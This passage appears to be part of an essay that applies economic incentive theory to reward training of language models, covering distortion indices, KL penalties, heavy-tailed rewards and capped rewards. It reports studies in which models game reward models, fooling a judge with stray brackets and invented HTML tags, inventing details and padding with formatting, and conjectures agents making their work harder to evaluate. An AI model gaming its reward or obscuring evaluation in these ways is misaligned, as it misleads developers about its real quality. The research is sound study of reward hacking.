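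In their model, a unit of quality i is worth wᵢ to the principal and, if the evaluation covers it, earns the agent a reward of rᵢ. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, and each further unit of effort on a quality improves it less than the last. It behaves as if it gave each quality the following weight:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the quality;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

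The number λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives, and the principal's values drive the rest. The distortion index Dᵢ is the agent's weight on quality i divided by the principal's weight, wᵢ. Every quality that the evaluation does not cover has an index of 1 − λ, which is lower than that of any covered quality, so effort moves away from the uncovered ones.

Suppose a reward model scores the clarity of an answer but not its accuracy. The developer values both at 1, and the reward for clarity is also 1. If each quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. The index for clarity is always 1, and the other results depend on λ as follows.

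| λ | Index for accuracy | Share of effort on accuracy | Value to the developer, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1% | 77% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 71% |

Effort on accuracy falls much faster than the developer's total value, because the last units of effort contribute the least. In the bottom row, the agent cares only about the reward, as in the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

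Wang and Huang suggest calculating the index before releasing a system. An employer rarely knows exactly how a supervisor's opinion responds to each part of a job, but a developer can examine the reward model directly, or alter answers slightly and see how the scores change. Surveys of users or experts could supply the principal's weights. The developer would then watch the qualities with the highest and lowest indices most closely.

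The ranking is useful, but the index's absolute value is misleading. Wang and Huang state that the agent puts too little effort into any covered quality with an index below 1. Suppose the reward for clarity is 0.9 instead of 1, and λ is 0.5. The indices are then 0.95 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy, so by their rule the agent puts too little effort into both. But its total effort is fixed, so it cannot put too little into both, and 78 percent of its effort goes to clarity. The rule fails because only the relative sizes of the weights affect how an agent divides a fixed budget.

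### Testing the assumptions

In Wang and Huang's model, the reward competes with the principal's own objective, so with λ at zero the agent does exactly what the principal would choose. No pretrained model starts out that way. Suppose the starting model gives accuracy a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.2. With λ at 0.5, a reward of 0.8 for clarity and nothing for accuracy brings both weights to 0.5, and the agent divides its effort perfectly. An incomplete reward therefore does not always distort behaviour. It does in Wang and Huang's model because they assume that the agent would behave ideally without it.

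One proposed way to estimate λ is to compare an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. That makes sense for an employee, who can stop chasing a bonus on the day it ends. But a model trained to flatter will probably still flatter when nobody is scoring it, because training has changed its parameters. The comparison would then show little difference, and the estimate of λ would be near zero however badly the reward had distorted the model. To measure the effect of training, the developer has to compare the model with an earlier version.

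The assumption of a fixed effort budget is another weak point. All computation is finite, as Wang and Huang observe, but a limit makes tasks compete only if the agent reaches it. Wang, Du and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models against reward models from the same two families, and in one of the four pairings the answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. If a budget quadruples while the share for unmeasured work falls from 50 to 20 percent, that work still receives 60 percent more effort than before. Wang and Huang prove that such work receives less effort than the ideal, which is compatible with an increase from the starting point. The experiment used the scores of two stronger reward models as the standard of true quality, and these scores stopped improving during training but did not collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues credit the KL penalty for this.

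A model also has no obvious equivalent of fatigue. Experimenters can build a penalty for effort into a task, as in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), where an agent is penalized for asking for information that mainly benefits the next agent in the team. A developer can similarly penalize a model for each token it uses. Without such a penalty, tasks may compete for other reasons. For example, a model can include both a summary and a fact in one response, but it cannot both answer a question and decline to answer it.

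Improving one quality may also improve another. Wang and Huang acknowledge that careful reasoning could improve a measured and an unmeasured quality together, but their formal model gives each quality a separate effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) instead restricts which combinations of qualities an agent can produce, and compares the resulting links between qualities to the substitutes and complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. A developer would have to measure these links in a real system.

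Wang and Huang also claim that their result holds for any training method. They mention no method in their proof, but they assume that every method produces an agent that behaves as if it maximized the same kind of weighted sum. They suggest testing this assumption by checking whether the agent's choices stay consistent as budgets and prices vary, but they report no results. Even if the assumption holds, two methods could produce very different values of λ from the same reward.

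Wang, Du and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection, which leaves the model unchanged, generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. They also stripped the formatting from answers to see how much it had inflated the score. After reinforcement learning with a Qwen model and a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35 percent of the gain in score that the stronger reward models did not confirm. Best-of-n selection produced no such effect with the same reward model. Some of this difference may be one of degree, since choosing among at most 256 answers cannot take a model very far from its usual behaviour, but it still gives developers a practical reason to care which method they use.

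### Neglect and exploitation

The multitask theory deals mainly with neglect of things the reward leaves out, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The system that circled for points in the boat race exploited its reward instead. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, uses the term reward hacking only for exploits, in which an agent takes shortcuts to a higher reward without completing the task. Neither failure requires bad intentions, since training reinforces whichever of the model's many outputs score well.

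Wang and Huang make a similar distinction but divide the cases differently. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent moves effort from unmeasured to measured qualities and does not interfere with the evaluation. In the Campbell regime, it puts some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents shift from the Goodhart regime to the Campbell regime once they become capable enough. An exploit such as circling for points falls between the two, because the agent leaves the scoring system intact but does nothing useful.

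The distortion index cannot describe such an exploit because it divides by the principal's weight on a quality, and a worthless activity has a weight of zero. Wang and Huang use padding as an example of an over-rewarded quality with an index above 1, but if the principal prefers short answers, extra length has a negative value, which their model does not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom's footnote on manipulation handles such exploits better because it treats the exploit as a separate task, though the principal still has to know that the task exists.

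Experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues show why the distinction matters. Neither family of reward models could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. When a user suggested a wrong answer, a response that adopted it scored about as well as one that did not, so training neither corrected nor noticeably worsened the tendency to adopt such answers. The Qwen reward model did, however, score invented details above honest expressions of uncertainty, and the models trained against it ended up inventing details in 97 to 100 percent of cases.

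The Llama reward model favoured displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. After training against it, the Qwen model left 67 percent of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10 percent, and the Llama model left 98 percent unanswered, up from 21 percent. The Llama model's share of correct answers fell from 35 percent to 2 percent. Neither reward model measured accuracy, so that omission alone cannot explain why accuracy fell so much further with the Llama reward model than with the other. It fell further because the Llama reward model rewarded a habit that replaced answering. These were small models, with three training runs for each pairing, so the percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

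A developer needs different tests for the two failures. She can find neglect by measuring the unrewarded qualities before and after training, and exploits by looking for answers that score much higher than others of the same quality. To find exploits, Wang, Du and colleagues paired answers that the stronger reward models rated about equally but the training reward model scored differently, and had another model describe the differences. The higher-scoring answers tended to have more formatting, bullet points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers.

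The case for a weak reward also differs between neglect and exploits. A weak reward helps against neglect only if the model's existing behaviour is worth keeping, and a small reward may do as much damage as a large one if the model can shift freely between tasks. Limiting training can help against exploits because the model takes time to find them. In the pairing where formatting eventually accounted for 35 percent of the unconfirmed gain, it had contributed nothing by step 100 of 600. Stopping there would have avoided that exploit but also lost some of the real improvement that came later.

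## KL penalties and other ties to a model's starting behaviour

The KL penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and its reference policy, which is the model's behaviour before the reward training. For a single prompt, training then aims at the highest value of

Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are its probabilities under the trained model and the reference policy. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and largest when the model often gives answers that it used to give rarely.

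### What the penalized model does

Raising π(y) a little adds r(y) to the average reward and β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) to the penalty, per unit of probability. At the optimum, no transfer of probability from one answer to another can bring a gain, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers, this means

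π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

When one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7. The incentive strength is 1/β, which plays the same role as α in a pay contract. At a strength of zero the model keeps its starting behaviour, and as the strength grows without limit the model comes to give only the answer with the highest reward.

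At the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other, whatever the penalty strength β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes reward training at this optimum as a filter, because it changes how often the model gives accepted answers but not the mix among them. If a model gives a sound proof three times as often as a faulty one before training, and both get the same reward, the ratio stays at three to one.

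An answer's rarity also provides less protection than one might expect, because the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as the answer becomes rarer. If the reference policy gives an answer with probability p, the penalty for a model that always gives it is β log(1/p). This is 3.9β for an answer that appeared once in 50 attempts and 13.8β for one that appeared once in a million.

### A worked example with three answers

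*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a model can answer a prompt in three ways.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The third answer is the worst, but it has a superficial feature that raises its score from the reward model. Gans calculates the average quality at the start and in the limit, and the formula for π* gives the values in between.

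| β | Share of answer 1 | Share of answer 2 | Share of answer 3 | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 42% | 2% | 0.562 | 0.762 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
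| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Reward rises steadily down the table, while quality rises and then falls. A moderate incentive mostly moves the model from answer 2 to answer 1, which is better and has a much higher reward. The reward gap between answers 1 and 3 is only 0.02, so only a strong incentive shifts the model much between them. Quality peaks at a β of about 0.035. With β below about 0.0083, the developer would have done better to skip the reward training.

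She would see no warning sign in the model's ordinary output. Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the reference policy's answers, which most people would consider good for a reward model.

The best β also depends on the true quality of answer 3, which she does not know. If that answer is harmful, with a quality of −1, the best β rises to about 0.055. If its quality is 0.95, she should make β as small as she can, because the reward model correctly scored it highest. The rewards and starting probabilities are the same in all these cases, so she cannot calculate the best β from them.

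The exploit's starting probability matters less. If answer 3 had a starting probability of 2 in 100,000, she would probably never see it in a sample, but the β at which training starts to do harm would only fall from 0.0083 to 0.0022.

Gans proves that if the reward equals true quality, training on it helps at any β. Even then, he sees another reason for restraint, which is that the aim may change. If a model has learned to give only the best answer under one weighting of, say, helpfulness and caution, it has lost answers that would have suited another user or a later policy better.

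### Early stopping and reference resets

Stopping training early corresponds to a particular value of β. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(ηr(y)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t steps, the model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(ηt·r(y)), which matches the optimum for β = 1/(ηt). Stopping after half as many steps halves the incentive strength. Real training follows this rule only loosely, but stopping early is still the same kind of limit as a KL penalty.

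The same arithmetic applies to reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current model. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/β), so i full rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β/i. In the three-answer example, ten rounds at β = 0.05, which looks safe, are equivalent to one round at β = 0.005, and quality falls to 0.555. A developer who resets the reference needs to count the rounds, because the KL divergence from the latest reference will look small throughout.

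### How far the penalty resembles weak pay

A strong KL penalty and a small bonus both make the agent respond less to the measure and do more of what it would have done anyway. For a model, that includes repeating the reference policy's mistakes.

The penalty also discourages improvements as much as it discourages exploits. Suppose the model had a fourth answer with the same starting probability and reward as answer 3, but with a quality of 1. Any β that keeps the exploit rare would keep this answer just as rare. A KL penalty discourages everything the reference policy did not already do, whereas cutting a sales commission does not make it harder for an employee to learn to serve customers well.

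An employer can also weaken the bonus for one task and leave the others alone, whereas a single KL coefficient β applies to all of a model's behaviour. If the developer trusts the reward for correct code but not the reward for a pleasant tone, raising β weakens the effect of both.

The penalty is easier to use than a small bonus in one respect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor doesn't care how he divides his hours, so even a one-dollar bonus moves all of them to the measured task. With a KL penalty, a weak incentive has only a weak effect, because the reference policy gives each answer a definite starting probability. At a β of 0.5, the third answer's share is still about 2 percent.

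### What happens in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew the best-known curves in which quality rises and then falls. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. As a language model moved away from its starting point, the large reward model's score for it rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, this score roughly followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point. The formula peaks where log d = a/b − 1, but a developer can estimate a and b only from the large reward model's scores, so she cannot use the formula to decide in advance where to stop. In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the large reward model's score at a given distance from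 the start, and its effect was much like that of stopping early.

Image generators show the trade-off. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the objects, numbers and positions that a prompt asked for, with an automatic check as the reward. They also scored the images with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training. The untrained generator scored 0.63 on the check and 9.70 on HPSv3. After 2,000 steps without a KL penalty, the scores were 0.94 and 6.91, so the images matched the prompts much better but looked worse. With a penalty weight β of 0.01, the scores were 0.81 and 10.17.

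The penalty therefore protected image quality but reduced much of the improvement on the check. In a separate counting task, the score after 2,000 steps was 0.77 without a penalty, 0.56 at a β of 0.01 and 0.41 at 0.04. Penalized models learn more slowly and all the runs had the same number of steps, so longer training might have recovered some of this loss.

He and colleagues then tried penalizing only suspicious images, those that ranked much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models. These made up about 10 percent of each batch. Together with reference resets and extra reward for variety, this brought the check score to 0.95 and the HPSv3 score to 9.27. The check score matches that of training without a penalty, but the HPSv3 score is still below the untrained generator's. The method works only if the other reward models do not make the same mistakes as the training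 reward.

Whether a penalty helps depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on school maths problems. In some runs, a program checked the answer and its format. In others, the program checked only the format, and a small language model given the right answer scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems the trained models solved.

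| Reward and model size | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger model solved 37.5 percent of the problems before training. When it trained on the judge's scores without a limit, it almost stopped solving problems, and the KL penalty prevented this. Models in these runs had learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. When the program provided the reward instead, the models had less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. This is one reason some developers now leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers.

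#### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization, shown in the last column of the table, does not tie the model to its starting behaviour. It subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective. The gradient norm measures how steeply the average reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly, so the penalty steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors. If two answers are nearly alike, their true quality should be similar, so a large difference in reward suggests that the reward model is wrong about at least one of them.

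They also tested reference resets on a summarization task, with a large reward model as the judge. Resets raised the share of summaries that the judge preferred to a human-written reference from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for one model. They also raised it for two others, but made no real difference for the fourth. In theory, a lower β should have done equally well, but the researchers tried a range of values for the first model and none matched the resets. They attribute this to the gradient norm falling late in each round, when the model has settled where the reward is more accurate. The formula for the optimum therefore leaves out the route that training takes, which matters in practice.

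Gradient regularization is a poor match for weak incentives, because it lets the model move any distance from its starting behaviour as long as the reward surface stays smooth. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot detect when a reward model is wrong over a wide, smooth region, for example because it favours every confident answer. Training with the method might even move the model towards such a region.

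#### When a penalty removes a benefit

Li and colleagues found a case where the tie to the reference policy did harm. They trained a model with only 101,706 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checking program accepted the right answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer. Before reward training, the model gave the right answer 44 percent of the time, and about 13 percent of the probability it put on accepted answers was on wrong ones.

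In one version, the program accepted each wrong answer on a single problem and rejected it on the other 63. Training without a penalty reduced the wrong share to about 2.5 percent, even though the program rewarded the wrong answer as highly as the right one. The model used the same parameters for every problem, so learning not to give that answer on the 63 problems also made it less likely to give it on the remaining one. Raising β to 0.3 kept the model at its original mix of right and wrong accepted answers, as the formula predicts, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

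In another version, the program accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, so none of them trained the model to avoid it. At a somewhat higher learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only if the starting mix is better than the one training would reach. Their model is tiny, they planted the errors themselves, and the size of the training steps affected whether errors grew or shrank. But the result still refutes the idea that a stronger penalty is always the cautious choice.

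### Rare answers with extreme rewards

A KL penalty can also fail to control the reward at all. Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved this for heavy-tailed rewards, where very high scores become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution. With such rewards, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays below any limit the developer sets (restated in Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*).

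The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. Suppose answers with a combined starting probability of p have a reward of (log 1/p)². Moving a share s of the model's output to them adds at most about s·log(1/p) to the divergence, so a limit of 0.1 allows a share of 0.1/log(1/p). The average reward then rises by about 0.1·log(1/p). For one-in-a-million answers, the share is 0.7 percent and the gain is 1.4. For answers a million times rarer, the share is half as large but the gain is twice as large, and the gain has no limit as the answers get rarer. More than 99 percent of the output is the same as before, so users may notice no improvement while the reward climbs.

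With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so raising β does not help. This result cannot hold literally for a real model, which can produce only finitely many answers of a given length. Zhang and colleagues add that the scores of common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. In practice, a small average KL divergence does not prove that the model has stopped optimizing for extreme scores.

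Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which for an order a above 1 is

(1/(a − 1)) log Σ π(y)^a / π_ref(y)^(a−1).

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches KL divergence as a approaches 1. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1. The chi-squared divergence rises with an answer's rarity under the starting model, while KL divergence rises only with the logarithm of that rarity. Moving 0.7 percent of the output to one-in-a-million answers stays within a KL limit of 0.1 but produces a χ² of about 50.

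With a limit on χ², the best probability for each answer is proportional to π_ref(y) times the amount by which r(y) exceeds a threshold, and is zero if r(y) falls below it. Above the threshold, probability grows linearly with reward rather than exponentially. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0.48 eliminates answer 2 and gives answer 3 a probability of 4.5 percent. Average quality is 0.878, slightly better than the 0.862 achieved with the best KL penalty. The developer still has to choose how strict the limit is, because loosening it until the threshold reaches 0.62 makes the model give only answer 3.

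Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. This bounds the proxy but does not show that quality improves. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, and scored its answers with a stronger reward model. Under KL, the training reward and the stronger model's score did not reliably rise together. The relationship was steadier with higher orders of Rényi divergence. Because they created most of the extreme scores themselves, the experiments show what happens when tails are heavy, but not how common heavy tails are.

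Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, defend χ² penalties with an argument about true quality. Measure reward and quality in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation there. Quality is then ρ times the reward plus a remainder that the reward does not predict. Departing from the reference policy can lower the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so

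gain in quality ≥ ρ × (gain in reward) − √((1 − ρ²)χ²).

In the three-answer example with a threshold of 0.48, this guarantees an average quality of at least 0.80; the actual average is 0.878. The developer can estimate ρ before training by having careful reviewers grade a sample of the reference policy's answers. She may still miss a rare exploit, which would make her estimate of ρ too high.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-ranked fraction of a base distribution. This goes further by limiting how many times more likely any single answer can become.

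### Choosing β

A value of β from another project is little use unless both projects' rewards are on the same scale. The developer has to find a value by experiment, and to compare the results she needs a better measure of quality than the training reward, even if it is too slow or expensive to train on.

1. She grades a sample of the reference policy's answers and checks whether the reward correlates with the grades. At very small incentive strengths, quality changes in proportion to the covariance of reward and quality. If that is negative, even the mildest training will do harm, and she needs a better reward instead of a different β.
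2. She trains several models with widely spaced values, such as 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and saves copies of each along the way.
3. She has the reviewers grade answers from every copy and from the reference policy, without telling them which is which, and plots the grades against KL divergence.
4. She picks a β at which the grades have nearly stopped rising, then confirms the choice on prompts that she has not used before. Otherwise she may be selecting for quirks of the first sample.

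When the best β is uncertain, it is usually safer to set β too high than too low. At the KL optimum, a very large β returns the model to its starting behaviour, while a very small one can make the model much worse than it was at the start. In the three-answer example, quality is 0.78 when β is seven times its best value and 0.555 when β is one seventh of it. The exceptions are models whose starting behaviour is dangerous and models that would have corrected themselves during training, as in the multiplication experiment.

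When β is too small, the reward keeps rising while the reviewers' grades level off or fall. The highest-scoring answers also start to share the same formatting or stock phrases. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient norm rose as their models began to fool the judge, so the developer can use it as a warning sign without needing reviewers. She should check the largest changes in probability and the most extreme rewards as well as the averages, because a small average KL divergence can hide a few answers that have become thousands of times more likely.

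When β is too large, the reward and the KL divergence hardly change, the reference policy's known faults persist, and the grades improve each time β is lowered. If the grades improve on most prompts but collapse on a few, no single β will suit the whole model. A developer can then penalize the suspicious answers more heavily, as He and colleagues did, or correct the reward where it fails.

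## Capped rewards and satisficing targets

A KL penalty weakens a reward equally at every score. A developer who trusts high scores less than low ones may prefer to reward improvement in full up to some level and no further, as firms do when they cap a bonus. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for the related habit of searching only until one finds an option that is good enough.

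### Four ways to stop at a level

The table compares four designs, where r is the score and c is the level the designer has chosen.

| Design | What the agent does | Below c | At c and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped reward | Maximizes the average of min(r, c) | Every extra point counts in full | Extra points earn nothing |
| Pass/fail threshold | Maximizes the probability that r ≥ c | Extra points count only if they help it reach c | Extra points earn nothing |
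| Satisficing | Picks any policy whose average r is at least c | It must do better | Any policy will do, including the highest-scoring one |
| Exact target | Picks a policy whose average r equals c | It must raise r | It stops at c, and must lower r if it is above |

Each design has a rough equivalent in employment. A salesperson may earn commission up to a maximum, or a fixed bonus for meeting a quota. A salaried employee who keeps her job as long as her work is acceptable resembles a satisficer. An exact target resembles an order for a fixed quantity.

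*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalizes Simon's idea of satisficing as a pass/fail utility, which is 1 for outcomes above a reference point and 0 for the rest. But Simon's decision-maker stops at the first acceptable option, while an agent that maximizes this utility will keep making success more certain.

The effect also depends on whether the designer applies the level before or after averaging over possible outcomes. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that wants an expected total of nine paperclips. One reader pointed out that this agent would accept a tiny chance of an enormous number. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 paperclips meets the target because it averages ten. An agent with a reward capped at nine values the same gamble at 0.09 and would rather make nine paperclips.

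Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project works on agents with exact targets, which it calls aspirations. Suppose a household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve. If it has x apples left, it asks its AI assistant to bring home 21 + (5 − x) apples. A satisficer could bring home a truckload and still meet its target, but an agent with an exact target could not.

A cap can also correct a weakness of small bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor puts all his hours into speed even if the bonus is one dollar. Suppose he is happy to work forty hours, and twenty-five hours on speed will finish the kitchen as early as the homeowner needs. If she pays for speed only up to that point, he gains nothing by hurrying for the other fifteen hours, and he will spend them on care if she asks. This works only if he knows when he has reached the cap. If luck also affects the finishing date, every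 extra hour on speed improves his chance of the full bonus, so he will spend all forty on it.

### How people respond to quotas and caps

As Bonham (2019) describes in *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation*, executives often receive no bonus below a minimum level of performance, a bonus that rises with performance over some range, and a fixed maximum above that range. He notes that firms keep using this structure although research suggests that it gives managers counterproductive incentives.

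Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, studied what managers do at the two kinks. In his formula, the bonus pool is

p × min(U′, max(E − L, 0)),

where E is the year's earnings, L is the threshold, U′ is the most by which earnings above L can count, and p is the share paid out. If p is 2 percent, L is $100 million and U′ is $50 million, the pool grows from nothing at earnings of $100 million to $1 million at $150 million, and then stays there.

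Managers can move some earnings between years, for example by delaying a delivery or writing off an asset early. Suppose they can move up to $10 million. Under the formula, their reasons for doing so depend on the year.

- With earnings of $80 million they can't reach the threshold, so they push $10 million into next year, when it may earn a bonus. Accountants call this taking a bath.
- With $120 million they bring $10 million forward, since a bonus now is worth more than an uncertain one later.
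- With $170 million they have passed the cap, so they again push $10 million into next year.

Healy tested these predictions on 94 large American companies, 30 of which had capped plans. He looked at accruals, the accounting adjustments that separate reported earnings from cash flow. To isolate the effect of the cap, he sorted company-years with capped and uncapped plans into ten groups with similar cash flow. When managers had passed the cap, accruals were lower than under uncapped plans in nine of the ten groups. When managers had a cap but had not reached it, accruals were higher in nine of the ten, as one would expect if they were now reporting earnings they had deferred.

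Healy's evidence has weaknesses, several of which he points out himself. He could not separate the adjustments managers chose from those that accounting rules required. A surge in demand, for instance, raises cash flow and reduces inventory, which looks like a manager hiding earnings above the cap. The matched comparison reduces this problem. However, changes in accounting methods, which managers do choose, did not follow the predicted pattern. Later results are mixed. According to *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, Holthausen and colleagues could not replicate all of Healy's findings in 1995, and in the same year Gaver and colleagues found the opposite, with managers smoothing earnings instead of making poor earnings look worse.

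Evidence for timing effects also comes from outside accounting. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of their fiscal year and lower at the start than in the middle, beyond normal seasonal variation. He expected this pattern if salespeople and executives with nonlinear pay cut prices, rushed customers or worked harder near the end of the fiscal year.

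A fixed bonus for reaching a threshold gives the strongest incentive just short of it. In *Threshold Incentives and the Sales Hockey Stick*, Sohoni, Bassamboo and colleagues distinguish a fixed bonus for passing a quota from a higher rate on each sale beyond it. With a fixed bonus of $1,000, a salesperson who is one sale short earns $1,000 from that sale and nothing from the next. Someone twenty sales short on the last day has no reason to make any of them.

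Moving results between periods has no obvious counterpart in most reward training, because a language model that receives a separate score for each answer has no surplus to carry over. It could matter for an AI agent that works through a queue of tasks under a daily cap. Giving up far below a threshold does have a counterpart, because a model that fails every attempt at a pass/fail test gets the same reward each time and so learns nothing from how the attempts differ.

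### The three-answer example with a cap

A cap of 0.6 changes the proxy rewards in Gans's three-answer example from 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 to 0.6, 0.48 and 0.6. Answer 3, the worst of the three, now ties with answer 1 instead of scoring higher. If the model samples from the two tied answers in their starting proportions of 49 to 2, it gives answer 1 about 96 percent of the time, and average quality is about 0.88. The best KL penalty without a cap gave an average quality of 0.862.

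A KL penalty produces this way of drawing when its coefficient β is small, because answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. The next table shows average quality with the penalty alone and with the penalty and the cap together.

| β | Quality without a cap | Quality with a cap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.858 |
| 0.035 | 0.862 | 0.872 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 | 0.880 |
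| 0.005 | 0.555 | 0.880 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.400 | 0.880 |

With the cap, a developer can set β far too low without ruining the model, but only if she puts the cap in the right place. Any cap above 0.48 and up to 0.62 gives a quality of 0.88 in the limit. At 0.63, answer 3 is still ahead and quality falls to 0.4 as before. At 0.48 or lower, all three answers tie and the model learns nothing.

The starting proportions favour answer 1 here because the exploit was rare to begin with. The capped reward itself does not, since a model that always gives answer 3 also collects 0.6 every time, with a quality of 0.4. If answers 1 and 3 had been equally common at the start, quality would have been 0.65, below the starting model's 0.743 in the original example.

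The other designs leave similar gaps. A satisficer that needs an average reward of at least 0.6 can give answer 3 every time. An agent aiming at exactly 0.6 cannot, because answer 3's reward of 0.64 is too high, but it can give answer 3 three quarters of the time and answer 2 the rest, for an average quality of 0.45. It could also reach 0.6 by mixing answers 1 and 2, for an average quality of 0.86.

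The contractor on a flat wage is equally indifferent, so he follows the homeowner's instructions. A capped reward likewise lets something else determine the choice among equally rewarded behaviors. This may be the starting model, an instruction or a second measure, and the designer has to supply a good one.

### Bounded rewards in language-model training

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, against a reward model and capped each score at 5 or a similar value. Lower ceilings reduced reward hacking, and raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had much the same effect.

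With a hard ceiling, each extra point of score counts in full below the cap and adds nothing above it. Fu and colleagues preferred a curve that flattens gradually. They subtracted the score of a reference answer from the score of the model's answer and applied the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), to the difference. The curve is steepest when the two scores are equal, which is where training begins. An answer that matches the reference score gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 10 points higher gets almost exactly 1.

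They compared this with other ways of reshaping the reward. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's, after a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 50% | 1.0 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
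| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The clipped reward failed completely even though it is bounded at any given moment, probably because the mean kept moving. As the model's scores rose, the ceiling rose with them, so there was always more to gain. Rescaling also uses moving limits, but its highest reward stays at 1, and a given gain in score counts for less as the range widens.

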